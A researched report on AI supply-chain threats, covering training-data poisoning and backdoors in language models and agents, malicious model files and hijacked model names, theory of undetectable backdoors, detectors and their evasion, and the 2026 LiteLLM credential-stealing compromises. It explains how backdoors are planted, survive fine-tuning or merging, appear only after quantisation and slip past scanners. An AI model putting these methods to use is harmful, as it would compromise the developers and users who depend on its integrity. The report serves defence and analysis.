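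Graf and colleagues got weaker results with poison aimed at a subject. They again poisoned 0.1% of the data, training models to prefer one brand to another, such as Citroën to Renault. In a model with 1.3 billion weights, the preference for the attacker's brand rose from 52.5% to 71.5%. After clean fine-tuning it fell to 54.0%, compared with 51.3% for a model that had never trained on the poison. The smallest model, with 65 million weights, kept about 40% of the effect, while the two largest kept less than 15%.

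Larger models retained more of the poisoned behavior in one experiment and lost more of it in the other. Perhaps a rule tied to a specific trigger survives because later training never involves it, while a general preference fades. But the two experiments also used different documents, model sizes and training methods, and nobody has published a direct comparison.

### When clean data helps the attacker

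Clarke and colleagues showed in November 2026 that mixing clean data with poisoned data can help an attacker plant a backdoor. Take a spam filter that already blocks "win prize", with both words at 1, and train it further on "win prize heron" alone, labelled harmless. After one correction, "win" and "prize" are at 0, and the filter delivers "win prize" with or without "heron". The attacker has broken the filter but has no backdoor. If the training set also includes "win prize", correctly labelled as spam, the filter can get both labels right only by treating "heron" as the difference.

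Clarke and colleagues found this in a real network that reads handwritten digits. They trained it further on 500 pictures of the digits 0 to 4, each with a white patch in a corner and the false label "7", along with correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When they put the patch on new 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s, the network read 9.8% of them as 7. When they added 9,000 clean pictures of 0 to 4 to the training data, the figure rose to 60.5%. Adding the same number of clean 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s lowered it to 6.2%, so the extra data helped the attack only when it showed the poisoned digits without the patch.

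The German-speaking model behaved in the same way. It wrote its number lists in response to requests from a user called Michael. A student model that trained only on 5,000 of these lists never replied in German. A student that also trained on 100,000 clean lists for other users replied in German to 72% of the test prompts that mentioned Michael and to none of the others.

The researchers offer a simple formula for the strength of the backdoor, *L*, on a scale from 0 to 1:

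*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*<sub>p</sub> + *c*/(*a* + *q* × *n*<sub>c</sub>))

Here *n*<sub>p</sub> and *n*<sub>c</sub> are the numbers of poisoned and clean examples, and *q* runs from 0 for unrelated clean data to 1 for clean data that differs only in lacking the trigger. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly the model's old responses to the task and to the trigger persist. With the researchers' values of 50 and 1,500, 5,000 poisoned examples alone give *L* = 1/(1 + 0.3 + 30), or about 0.03. Adding 100,000 closely matched clean examples reduces the 30 to 0.015 and raises *L* to 0.76. If the clean data is unrelated, *L* stays at 0.03. The researchers picked the constants for illustration, so the closeness of 0.76 to 72% doesn't confirm the formula.

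A developer who tests a suspicious batch of data by training a model on it alone could therefore find nothing and approve it. However, Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned only two small language models and did not test training from scratch. The German backdoor needed at least about 500 poisoned lists, and it disappeared when general instruction data replaced the matching clean lists. Clean data can also weaken the effect, as people would expect. In an experiment by Schrodi and colleagues that the paper cites, taking 25% of the data from an unaffected model almost stopped a similar transfer.

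### How well the defences work

Filters work well on some kinds of data. *TraceGuard* (2026) describes a filter for captioned images that detected an average of 98.4% of the poisoned examples in 19 datasets and wrongly flagged 5.4% of the clean ones. Three other filters detected between 7% and 47% of the poisoned examples. For voice commands, *Clustering Unsupervised Representations as Defense against Poisoning Attacks on Speech Commands Classification* (2026) reports a filter that removed over 98% of the poisoned recordings in most tests and never more than 8% of the clean ones.

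Even these rates may be too low if an attack needs only a few examples. In the voice experiment, a filter removed 99% of the poisoned recordings but left 54, and a few dozen were enough to make the attack's success rate jump. To get 250 documents past a filter that catches 98.4%, an attacker would have to plant roughly 15,600, about 60 times as many. That is probably too many for a bribed contractor to plant, but not for a program that posts comments automatically.

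Filtering text is harder because the poison can look like good writing. *The Privacy Fallacy of Crowdsourced Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes a test that mixed 100 poisoned examples with 5,040 harmless ones from a mathematics dataset. Most filter set-ups caught none of the poisoned examples. Balcells Obeso and colleagues found in October 2026 that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave. Bouaziz and colleagues, cited by Souly's team, taught a model a secret response without putting either the prompt or the response in the training data.

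Some filters compare new data with a small set that the developer trusts, so an attacker can target that set too. *SAGE* (2026) cites tests in which five such defences collapsed when less than 1% of the trusted set was poisoned. A single poisoned image among 100 made one detector perform worse than guessing.

Deduplication removes repeated documents, but it did not affect whether planted comments survived in Graf and colleagues' tests. An attacker can also easily avoid repetition. Hu and colleagues had a language model cover 10,000 technical topics in 50 styles each, producing half a million different documents. Some developers rewrite web text with a model before training. In Graf and colleagues' tests, this destroyed gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the false claims, as one would expect of a faithful rewrite.

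Developers can avoid some of these problems by stripping out comments, favouring sites with editors, and recording where data came from so that they can trace bad data later. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different dates and treating recently added comments as suspect. When mixing data from several sources, developers can also remove names, tags and templates that set one source apart. Clarke and colleagues removed the users' names in nine versions of the German experiment, and the backdoor disappeared every time. This works only if developers remove the right feature, which they have to identify themselves.

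Further training on clean data doesn't reliably remove a backdoor. It slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, but the file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent worked on 92.0% of requests after the first round of clean training and 92.7% after the last. Retraining from scratch without the poisoned documents should work, but the developer has to identify them and pay for the whole training run again. For agents, Hu and colleagues think checking risky commands before they run is more practical, since it doesn't require knowing the trigger.

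### Poisoning outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that somebody had already used their expired-domain attack by searching for domains that had changed owner and now served different pictures. They found one such domain in the smaller of two datasets, and its new owner was a speculator showing advertisements. They also examined a few thousand domains in LAION-400M and found nothing malicious. The search is several years old and covered only this type of attack.

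Some people now poison data openly. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who want to flood the web with misleading text, and artists who use Nightshade, a tool that subtly alters pictures to make them harder for models to learn from. The article gives no example of a commercial model that these pictures damaged, and it points out that AI companies filter and review their data.

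ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation*, which also promotes a related conference panel, says that hostile states are looking for ways to compromise American military AI and that training data is one possible target. Its evidence is weak. It cites the 250-document study, which was a laboratory experiment, and wrongly applies it to models "of any size". It also cites experiments in which researchers hijacked ChatGPT and Gemini with instructions hidden in documents, but the chatbots read those documents while answering, not during training.

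The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts, is a better example. According to ExecutiveGov, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists described a coordinated attempt by the network to get AI models to repeat Russian propaganda, and the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab found that popular chatbots cite its sites. This is reasonable evidence that someone is trying to influence the models, but not that the attempt changed any model's weights, because a chatbot can cite a page it has just found through a web search. A better test would be to ask the chatbots the same questions with web search turned off and compare their answers with those of a model trained before the network existed.

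A successful backdoor would be hard to discover from outside, so the lack of confirmed cases is only mildly reassuring. TechRadar argues that hospitals, banks and government agencies may be more attractive targets than the big chatbots, because their models often rely on narrower datasets with fewer checks. The experiments give this some support. A contractor who writes a few hundred of a hospital's fine-tuning examples already has access to the training data, while an outsider who wants to poison a web-trained model has to get past crawlers and filters and then wait for the next training run.

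## How can a shared model carry an attack?

Anyone can upload a model to a sharing site such as Hugging Face, and a downloaded model can be dangerous in two ways. The file may contain ordinary malicious code, which runs on the computer that opens it and can steal passwords or install other programs. Or the weights themselves may give the model a backdoor, even if the file contains nothing else. A safer file format protects against malicious code but not against a backdoor, because a backdoored model's weights are ordinary numbers.

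### Code in the model file

A program that is using a model holds it in the computer's memory as a set of objects. To save the model, the program converts these objects into a string of bytes, which is called serialization. Loading the model reverses this step. Most AI software uses the programming language Python, and for years the usual way to save a model was pickle, Python's own serialization format.

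A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding saved objects, which Python carries out in order. One kind of instruction makes Python look up a function by name and run it with inputs from the file. To rebuild a date, for instance, the file names the date function and gives it a year, month and day. But the file can name almost any function, including the one that passes commands to the operating system, so an attacker can make the victim's computer download and run a program. This happens during loading, before anyone uses the model. If the file also contains the genuine weights, the model works normally afterwards.

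In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported roughly one hundred models on Hugging Face containing code that, according to Cesarano and Monperrus, would run on any machine that loaded the models. At least one opened a connection through which a stranger could control the computer. Security researchers may have uploaded some of the models as experiments. *Malicious AI Models Undermine Software Supply-Chain Security*, an article in Communications of the ACM, describes what such code could do on a company's build server, the machine that assembles its software. For example, it could replace a library with an older, insecure version, weakening products that have nothing to do with AI.

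Unsafe file loading was among the most frequent complaints in a sample of 753 security-related posts that Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), of Adelaide University, sorted by hand. They drew the sample from 312,868 such posts on Hugging Face and the code-sharing site GitHub. Developers have remedies for unsafe loading, but the researchers found few for faults in models and data.

Hugging Face checks uploads with several scanners, including PickleScan, which looks for the names of functions known to be dangerous. In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs found two malicious models that had got past it. The attackers had put their code at the beginning of the pickle and damaged the rest. Python runs the instructions in order, so it ran the malicious code before it reached the damaged part and stopped. PickleScan tried to read the whole file first and reported an error instead of a threat.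 Hugging Face removed the models within a day, and PickleScan now handles damaged files. In December 2025 JFrog described three more ways to evade PickleScan, one of which required only a misleading file extension.

Protect AI, another company that scans models on the site, had checked 4.47 million model versions by April 2025 and reported about 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models. A harmless model can be flagged for calling an unusual function, so the number of real attacks is probably far smaller.

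### What safetensors fixes

A safetensors file contains only data, with no instructions to run. It begins with a list giving the name, number format, dimensions and position of each block of weights, followed by the weights themselves, which the loading program copies into memory. An attacker could still look for a programming error in the loader, but an attack through pickle needs no such error because the format works by running functions.

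PyTorch's developers have also made pickle files safer to load by allowing only a short list of functions, a restriction that has been on by default since early 2025. In April 2025, they disclosed that a malicious file could run code in older versions even with the restriction on.

Models with an unusual design often include their own Python code in the download folder. The user has to approve this code, which can do anything that other Python code can. The folder may also offer the same weights in both pickle and safetensors formats, and an old program may load the pickle version. An attack named Sleepy Pickle uses code in the pickle file to put a backdoor in the model's weights as the model loads. If the victim then saves the altered model as a safetensors file, the new file contains no code, but the backdoor remains in the weights.

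### Taking over a model's name

Programs usually download a model using its author's name and the model's name. If the author deletes their account, the author's name can become available, and an attacker can register it and upload a different model at the old address. Every program that still uses that address then downloads the attacker's model. This resembles buying expired web domains to poison image datasets, except that the attacker supplies a finished model and doesn't have to wait for someone to train one on poisoned data.

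Palo Alto Networks' research team, Unit 42, demonstrated the attack in September 2025. They registered the abandoned names of models still offered in Google's and Microsoft's cloud catalogues, and uploaded models containing code that connected back to the researchers. Deploying these models through the catalogues gave them access to the cloud environments where the models ran. When a model changes owners, Hugging Face forwards requests from the old name to the new one, but if somebody else registers the old name, requests go to their model instead. Google responded by checking daily for abandoned models. Developers can protect themselves by specifying the hash of the exact version they want, which a replacement won't match.

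An attacker can also publish a tampered model under a name that resembles a trusted developer's. In 2023 the French company Mithril Security edited the weights of an open model from EleutherAI so that the model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon, then uploaded it under the name "EleuterAI". A scanner for malicious code would not have flagged it, because the model contained none.

### How a backdoor passes to other models

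Most people who download a large model change it before they use it, so an attacker has to consider whether a backdoor will survive the changes. The toy spam filter with the trigger "heron" is again a useful model. Its final weights were 1 each for "win" and "prize" and −2 for "heron", and it blocked any total above zero. Here is what several common changes do to it:

| Change | Weight of "heron" | Total for "win prize heron" | Backdoor |
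|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on ordinary mail without "heron" | −2 | 0 | Works |
| One round of fine-tuning on "win prize heron", labelled spam | −1 | 3 | Gone |
| Averaging with a clean filter | −1 | 1 | Gone |
| Averaging with another copy of the poisoned filter | −2 | 0 | Works |
| Rounding weights to whole numbers | −2 | 0 | Works |

Fine-tuning removes this backdoor only if the new data contains the trigger with the right answer, and a developer who doesn't know the trigger can't deliberately add such examples. In the poisoning experiments on real models, the file-path backdoor in Hu and colleagues' largest agent still worked on more than nine in ten test requests after three rounds of clean training. But the brand preference that Graf and colleagues planted without a trigger mostly faded.

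Merging combines models that share a base, often by averaging their weights. Merging dilutes a backdoor that only one of the models has, but not one they all inherited from the base. An attacker who expects dilution can make the backdoor stronger to compensate. If "heron" has a weight of −10 in the backdoored filter and 0 in a clean one, averaging leaves it at −5, which is still enough for the backdoor to work. *BadMerging* (Zhang et al., 2024) demonstrated backdoors in image models that were designed to survive merging.

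Distillation usually doesn't transfer a backdoor from the teacher model to the student. The student learns from the teacher's answers, which don't show the hidden behaviour unless a question contains the trigger. The exception, studied by Clarke and colleagues, is when a teacher's behaviour transfers covertly through lists of numbers. This requires the teacher and student to start from the same weights.

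Compression can even create a backdoor. Suppose the attacker gives "heron" a weight of −1.6. The total for "win prize heron" is then 0.4, so the filter blocks the message and passes every test. A user who rounds the weights to whole numbers to save memory turns −1.6 into −2, and the message gets through. Egashira and colleagues did this to real language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024). Their models behaved well at full precision and misbehaved once quantised, so a user would have had to test the compressed copy to detect the attack.

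In theory, an attacker can plant a backdoor that standard training cannot remove. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for any neural network there is another of similar size, one layer deeper, that gives identical answers and that standard training cannot change. Suppose a network stores a number three times and uses the middle value. Training adjusts a weight only if a small change to it would affect the output, and slightly changing one copy has no effect, so all three stay the same. A buyer would soon notice if the whole model never learned anything, but an attacker needs to protect only the part that contains the backdoor.

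### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

The main result of the same paper is about detection. Goldwasser, Kim, Vinod Vaikuntanathan and Or Zamir imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company delivers an accurate model but keeps a secret key that lets it reverse the decision on any application by making a tiny change, such as altering the last digits of the requested amount. It could then sell this service to rejected applicants.

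The backdoor counts as undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish the model from one that an honest company would have trained. A test is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The researchers proved two versions, which differ in what the tester may see. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that a black-box tester can only query the model and see its answers, while a white-box tester also gets every weight and all the training data.

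The black-box version works for any model and uses digital signatures. The company adds a second calculation that runs beside the original model and checks whether one part of each input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the calculation changes the output. Otherwise the original model's answer stands. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one input on which the altered model behaves differently. Seeing some of the doctored applications doesn't help it produce new ones either. But anyone who can inspect the network may notice that it contains a signature checker, which a loan model doesn't need.

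For white-box testers, the proof covers only a simple type of network with one hidden layer. The network multiplies the input by random weights that never change, applies a cosine to each result, and trains only the final layer, which weighs the cosines against one another:

decision = sign of Σ *w*<sub>i</sub> cos(2π(*g*<sub>i</sub> · *x* + *b*<sub>i</sub>))

Here *x* is the input, the *g*<sub>i</sub> and *b*<sub>i</sub> are random, and the *w*<sub>i</sub> come from training. The dishonest company trains on the right data with the right program. It cheats only when it draws the random numbers, choosing them so that adding the same secret key *k* to any input shifts every *g*<sub>i</sub> · *x* by about a whole number plus one half. The extra half is half a turn, which changes the sign of each cosine. If two cosines are 0.9 and 0.3 and their trained weights are 2 and −1, the total is 1.5 and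 the bank approves the loan. Adding the key changes the cosines to −0.9 and −0.3 and the total to −1.5, so the bank rejects the loan.

To anyone without the key, these numbers look as random as honestly drawn ones, which have no such key. An efficient test for the backdoor would solve continuous learning with errors, the known problem of telling the two kinds of numbers apart. The researchers proved a similar result for another one-layer network, which replaces the cosine with the simpler function common in modern networks.

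Proof that the company ran the agreed program on the agreed data would not be enough to protect the bank. The bank would also have to supply the random numbers itself or get proof that the company generated them honestly. However, anyone who sees a single application before and after the company's change can find the key by subtracting one version from the other.

### Whether the assumptions still hold

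Both proofs assume that certain mathematical problems are hard, which nobody has proved. The black-box version needs one-way functions, which are easy to compute and hard to reverse. If none existed, every digital signature scheme would fail too. Some signature schemes rely only on hash functions, and the lattice results of 2026 do not affect those.

The cosine version depends on lattice problems. A lattice is a regular grid of points in many dimensions, and finding a very short step from one point to another appears to be hard even for a quantum computer. This was briefly in doubt in August 2026, when Simon (2026) presented a method in *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* that would have solved several lattice problems efficiently on a quantum computer. Days later, Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026) proved in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not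 Solve DCP* that the method could not work, and published computer-checkable code for their results. Simon posted a revised paper in October, but the refutation stands, according to a specialist blog's running account, *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems* (2026).

On 30 November Anthropic published four papers on lattices, with results that an unreleased Claude model had helped find. One paper describes a quantum attack on the problems behind two US encryption standards. The attack is faster than earlier methods, but only for keys far larger than anyone uses. Three researchers who reviewed the paper told NPR that the attack would require a quantum computer with more atoms than the observable universe (*Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption*, 2026). Vaikuntanathan, one of the four who proved the backdoor theorem, told NPR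 it was "very, very theoretical". MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration* reported that a panel of 21 independent cryptographers also found that the attack falls far short of breaking the standards.

An attack too slow to use in practice could still undermine the theorem, because it can count as efficient in the technical sense. The kind of lattice matters more, since the new attack exploits extra algebraic structure that the standards use to save time and space, whereas the backdoor relies on lattices in general. According to The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), Anthropic said that its other three papers had increased its confidence in lattices without that structure. The assumption behind the cosine version therefore still stands as of December 2026. The lattice papers don't affect the proof for the other one-layer network, which rests on the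 conjecture that it is hard to find a group of mutual acquaintances hidden in a large random network of people.

### From one-layer networks to language models

The theorem shows that someone who controls the training can build certain backdoors that no efficient test will find. It doesn't show that the backdoors people actually plant are hard to find, or that anyone can hide one this way in a large language model. One obstacle, according to *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026), is that the white-box proof compares a suspect network with random weights whose distribution is known. The weights of an ordinary trained model have no such simple description, so an attacker has no exact distribution to imitate. The paper proposes a construction for trained image classifiers with many layers.

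The cosine backdoor also gives its owner less power than it seems to, because someone without the key can efficiently find input changes that fool the network even better, as Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) point out in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*. They built a stronger backdoor for some deep networks. It requires a fixed random first layer that compresses the input into fewer numbers, and later layers that don't enlarge or shrink differences too much. The key lets its owner turn any input into a very different one that the network treats as almost the same. No one else can do this efficiently if standard cryptographic assumptions hold. If the first layer compresses its input enough, even unlimited computing power would barely help a tester distinguish the model from one without a backdoor.

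Other researchers have extended the theory to language models using obfuscation, which scrambles a program to hide how it works. Bogdanov and colleagues consider this approach far from practical, and it requires even the honest models to contain scrambled programs.

Kaneko (2026) argues in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* that an attacker who can only poison training data cannot make a backdoor cryptographically secret. If the poisoned examples teach a model a secret rule for recognising triggers, a defender with equally many labelled examples can run the same training program and learn the rule too. If the rule is too hard for anyone to learn from examples, the victim's model won't learn it and the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. With a simple secret rule, the attacker's success and the defender's rose together, and with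 a cryptographically hard one, neither did better than chance.

The defender still has to obtain examples of the trigger, perhaps after an attack has happened. Kaneko's proof is also about working out the trigger rule, not noticing that a backdoor exists. The limit it establishes applies to a stranger who posts poisoned comments on web pages, but not to a dishonest developer who uploads a finished model, because the developer can write the weights directly.

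### How well detectors work

Ordinary testing rarely reveals a backdoor. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes agents with a backdoor for stealing users' data. The triggers worked more than 94% of the time, yet the agents' scores on a standard conversation test fell by less than 1%. Triggers of two or more words were activated by accident in at most 0.3% of ordinary requests, compared with about 1% for single-word triggers.

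Testing every possible trigger is impractical for all but the shortest ones. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>15</sup> possible three-token triggers, and testing a thousand a second would take more than 30,000 years. *BackFlush* (2026) criticises existing detectors for relying on this kind of search and for assuming that a trigger is a few fixed words. Smarter searches can also pick up words that cause odd behaviour although no attacker planted them. This happened with the search in *Patronus* (2025), a detector for backdoors that pass from pre-trained language models to models derived from them.

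Newer detectors look inside the model. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) compares how fine-tuning changed a model's weights with the changes in models known to be clean. The method flagged every backdoored model in the paper. At first it also flagged two of six clean models, both trained with smaller adjustments at each step than the comparison models. After the researchers corrected for the overall size of the changes, it flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test. But six models is a small sample, and a detector that wrongly flagged 39% of clean models would still have about a 5% chance of passing all six. The method also requires a set of clean models fine-tuned from the same base, which a buyer may have to train.

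*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports success on all eight backdoored models tested, four of which came from other developers. The detector ranks groups of prompts by how suspicious the model's internal values are. One model had a backdoor that responded to users who expressed an obsession with Harry Potter. Prompts that merely mentioned Harry Potter, or that expressed an obsession with another fictional series, also stood out, so a tester may get close to a trigger without guessing it exactly. The signal appeared during training before the backdoor worked.

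Some detectors check requests while the model is in use, so they don't need to find the trigger in advance. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) describes one that scored between 0.987 and 0.992 in one set of tests, where 1 means it rated every request with the trigger as more suspicious than every clean one. It was nearly perfect on a backdoor that responded to details in a user's biography, where two rival methods that look for unusual values inside the model did little better than guessing.

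False alarms become a problem when such a check runs on every request. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) tests UNMASK, its detector for models that fill in missing words over several passes instead of writing from left to right. The test uses a setting that wrongly flags 5% of clean requests. At that rate, a service that answers a million requests a day would flag about 50,000 harmless ones.

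Attackers can also train against a known detector. In the test on fine-tuned weights, camouflage failed to lower the scores only because it did not alter layers 6 to 8, where the telltale changes were. An attacker who had read the paper would camouflage those layers first.

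## What happens when the software around a model is compromised?

A model needs other software to pass it requests, manage passwords and track costs. In 2026 attackers twice put malicious code into LiteLLM, one of the most widely used programs of this kind. Both times they targeted credentials, which are the passwords, keys and tokens that prove someone's identity to a computer.

LiteLLM is a free Python package. AI providers expect requests in different formats, and LiteLLM translates requests for more than 100 models into one common format, according to *Three’s a Crowd*, an analysis by the cloud-security company Wiz. An organisation can also run LiteLLM as a gateway, a server that all its programs go through to reach outside models. Providers identify a paying customer by an API key, a long string of characters that works like a password, and bill the key's owner for every request. The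 gateway stores the keys for every provider the organisation uses, as ITPro's *LiteLLM flaws allow full admin control and API-key theft* explains. The organisation then doesn't have to give each programmer the keys, but anyone who breaks into the gateway can take them all at once.

### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The March attack started with Trivy, a free tool from Aqua Security that checks software for known weaknesses. Aqua disclosed a break-in on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but the replacement took several days and Aqua didn't cancel all the old credentials at the same time. The company later said the intruder could have used a credential that still worked to steal the new ones, according to Help Net Security's *LiteLLM PyPI packages compromised in expanding TeamPCP supply chain attacks*.

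On 19 March the criminal group TeamPCP released a version of Trivy that stole credentials. It also took over 75 of the 76 version labels on the add-on that runs Trivy during automated builds, as BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* (2026) describes. A project that requested an older version by one of these labels therefore got the malicious one.

LiteLLM's build server ran Trivy automatically. *Security Townhall Updates*, by LiteLLM's chief executive and technology chief (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), lists three mistakes that made this so damaging. All build steps shared one environment, that environment contained long-lived keys for publishing releases, and the build did not specify which version of Trivy to use. The scanner could therefore read publishing keys it didn't need. On 24 March the attackers used stolen credentials to upload LiteLLM versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8 directly to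 PyPI, the main site for sharing Python packages.

In version 1.82.7 the malicious code was in LiteLLM's gateway component. Version 1.82.8 added a file that ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM. The code searched the computer for cloud keys, database passwords and similar secrets, encrypted them and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own.

The attack was discovered because of a bug in the malicious code. The code started a new copy of Python, which ran the startup file again and started another copy, and this repeated until the computer ran out of memory. Callum McMahon, a researcher at FutureSearch, investigated why his machine had frozen, found the file and published his findings, according to Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM*. Without the bug, the theft might have gone on for much longer.

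### Who was affected in March

Both versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI blocked them, according to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026). CryptoSlate's *Hackers sneak crypto wallet-stealing code into a popular AI tool* reports 46,996 downloads in 46 minutes. The block time given in an NHS Digital alert (2026), however, would make the exposure about three hours. LiteLLM told everyone who had installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC, when PyPI had finished deleting the files, to check their systems. The shorter estimates are probably right about when the block happened, but LiteLLM's longer window is safer for users to go by.

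Download counts don't measure the number of victims, because an automated build server may download the same package many times a day, while a company that keeps its own copy downloads it once and installs it on hundreds of machines. A company could also install a malicious version without choosing LiteLLM, because other software installs it automatically. CryptoSlate counted 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM, 88% of which would have accepted the malicious versions.

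In August the security company Hudson Rock examined a 153-gigabyte archive of stolen data. The company linked 118,829 records from build servers to 2,488 company domains, including those of Amazon's cloud business, Samsung, Cisco and Salesforce, according to Help Net Security's *153GB of stolen credentials surface after LiteLLM supply chain attack* (2026). Another company, CloudSEK, identified nearly 2,500 organisations in a separate dataset.

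The archive contains 433,909 files, about nine times the number of downloads CryptoSlate reported. Hudson Rock's co-founder attributed all the files to the 40 minutes. One infected machine could have sent several files, but some files may also have come from the Trivy attack five days earlier, which Snyk says used the same data-stealing code and infrastructure. CPO Magazine reported that the security company SOCRadar disputes that the exposure was limited to the 40 minutes.

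CloudSEK says its figure counts exposed organisations, not confirmed breaches. Owners can prevent harm by cancelling a stolen key before anyone uses it, but some may never learn of the theft. Many files contain working passwords but don't identify their owner, and others point to the wrong company. One set appeared to belong to the broadcaster SiriusXM until Hudson Rock traced it to a subsidiary, AdsWizz.

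### The breach at Mercor

Mercor is the best-known company to confirm that the attack harmed it. It recruits doctors, lawyers and other experts to produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Fortune (2026) reported that Mercor had confirmed a breach, linked to LiteLLM, that may have exposed sensitive company and user data.

It is much less certain what the thieves took. Lapsus$, an extortion gang, claimed to have hundreds of gigabytes of Mercor's data, according to The Record, while Hackread's *AI Firm Mercor Confirms Breach as Hackers Claim 4TB of Stolen Data* reports that the hackers claimed four terabytes. The gang published a sample that appeared to include internal Slack messages. Data Phoenix reported that Mercor's spokesperson described the company as one of thousands affected by the LiteLLM attack, but would not confirm that Lapsus$ had got its data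 that way. Mercor has traced a security incident to LiteLLM, but the public evidence doesn't establish that the data Lapsus$ was offering came from that incident.

Unconfirmed reports said that the stolen material included customers' datasets and details of their secret projects. A competitor could train on such data and learn which abilities another lab was working on. Meta stopped working with Mercor, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026). Halborn (2026), a security company, says that information from the breach helped outsiders work out how to reach Mythos, an Anthropic model with restricted access, but its account alone is thin evidence for so serious a claim.

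An intruder at a training-data company could also change the data, just as a bribed contractor could. There is no public evidence that anyone did this at Mercor.

### The second compromise

LiteLLM rebuilt its release process after March. It separated testing, security scanning and publishing, replaced its stored PyPI key with credentials that expire quickly, and began signing its Docker images, which bundle a program with everything it needs to run. IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM* reports that only an account tied to one laptop in the office could publish a release. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledged that on 21 October the new process built, signed and published a malicious version, 1.107.0.

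The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the company's investigation, which traced the attack back to May:

1. On 27 May LiteLLM published a configuration file that contained the master key to an experimental platform for AI agents. The team noticed the mistake and marked the exposed keys for cancellation, but nobody cancelled the master key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used that key to enter the platform. There they found an access token for GitHub, where LiteLLM keeps its code. It belonged to an owner of the project's account and had no restrictions, so it gave the attacker control over all the code.
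3. The attacker used this control to run build jobs that revealed the tokens of two more engineers.
4. Earlier in the week of the attack, LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule so that any two engineers could publish a release. The attacker started the release with one stolen token and approved it with another.

The attacker had also changed the release process to fetch its code from an account named "Berri-AI" instead of the real "BerriAI". In its first updates, LiteLLM blamed tokens left in log files, but it replaced that explanation in its final analysis.

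Several security companies spotted the malicious version within six minutes, according to TecnoAndroid's *LiteLLM compromesso* (2026), but it stayed on PyPI for more than an hour and a half. Wiz put downloads at about 49,000. That figure excludes the Docker images, which remained available until 14:20 UTC, an hour longer than the PyPI package. In March, the official Docker image was not affected because LiteLLM had pinned the versions of everything inside it. In October, anyone who downloaded the image labelled "latest" during those two and a half hours got the malicious code.

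The first round of repairs fixed the weaknesses TeamPCP had used, and the October attacker didn't poison a scanner or steal a PyPI key. But the repairs did not secure the accounts of the people who controlled the new process, and an owner's token was enough to change its rules. Requiring two engineers is also little protection when one attacker has both their tokens. Both attacks followed from credentials that a company knew were exposed but had not fully cancelled, Aqua's in March and LiteLLM's in May.

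### Which precautions would have helped

| Precaution | March | October |
|---|---|---|
| User installs only a fixed, older version | Effective | Effective |
| User waits three days before installing a new release | Would have been effective | Effective, according to a company that sells such a service |
| User compares the package with the public source code | Would have revealed the added code | Would have revealed the added code |
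| Publisher uses short-lived credentials | Not yet in use | In use, but the attacker controlled the process that receives them |
| Publisher separates its build environments | Not yet in use | In use, but an owner's token could override the controls |
| Publisher signs its Docker images | Not yet in use | In use, and the malicious images were signed |

Pinning, or fixing an exact version, protects users only if that version can't change afterwards. Pinning to a version label didn't protect projects that ran Trivy, because TeamPCP moved the labels. Pinning to a hash would have worked, as it does for shared models. Users also have to pin their packages' dependencies, which can number in the thousands in a large AI system. Pinning also doesn't protect someone who updates the pin during the two hours when the newest version is malicious.

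The download figures roughly indicate how many installations accepted the malicious versions. ITPro's *LiteLLM PyPI compromise* reported more than 95 million downloads a month, which is about 2,200 a minute, or roughly 100,000 in 46 minutes. The malicious versions accounted for nearly half that number in March, and the same calculation for October gives less than a quarter. More users may have pinned LiteLLM after the first attack, but the time of day could also explain some of the difference.

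A waiting period would have worked both times because PyPI removed the packages within hours. The Japanese company GMO Flatt Security holds back new packages for three days and says that the October attack harmed none of its customers, according to @IT's *Pythonを起動するだけで認証情報が盗まれる LiteLLMに混入した悪性コードの正体* (2026). However, a delay also holds back urgent security fixes. Security companies noticed the October release almost immediately, so an attack can be discovered even if all users wait, although in March it was a victim who raised the alarm.

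Comparing a package with its source code is the most underrated of these checks. In both attacks, the malicious files were in the packages but not in the project's public code. After March, LiteLLM compared 20 earlier releases with their source code to show that they were safe. But the check would miss malicious code that an attacker had also put in the public source, and the October attacker had enough access to do that.

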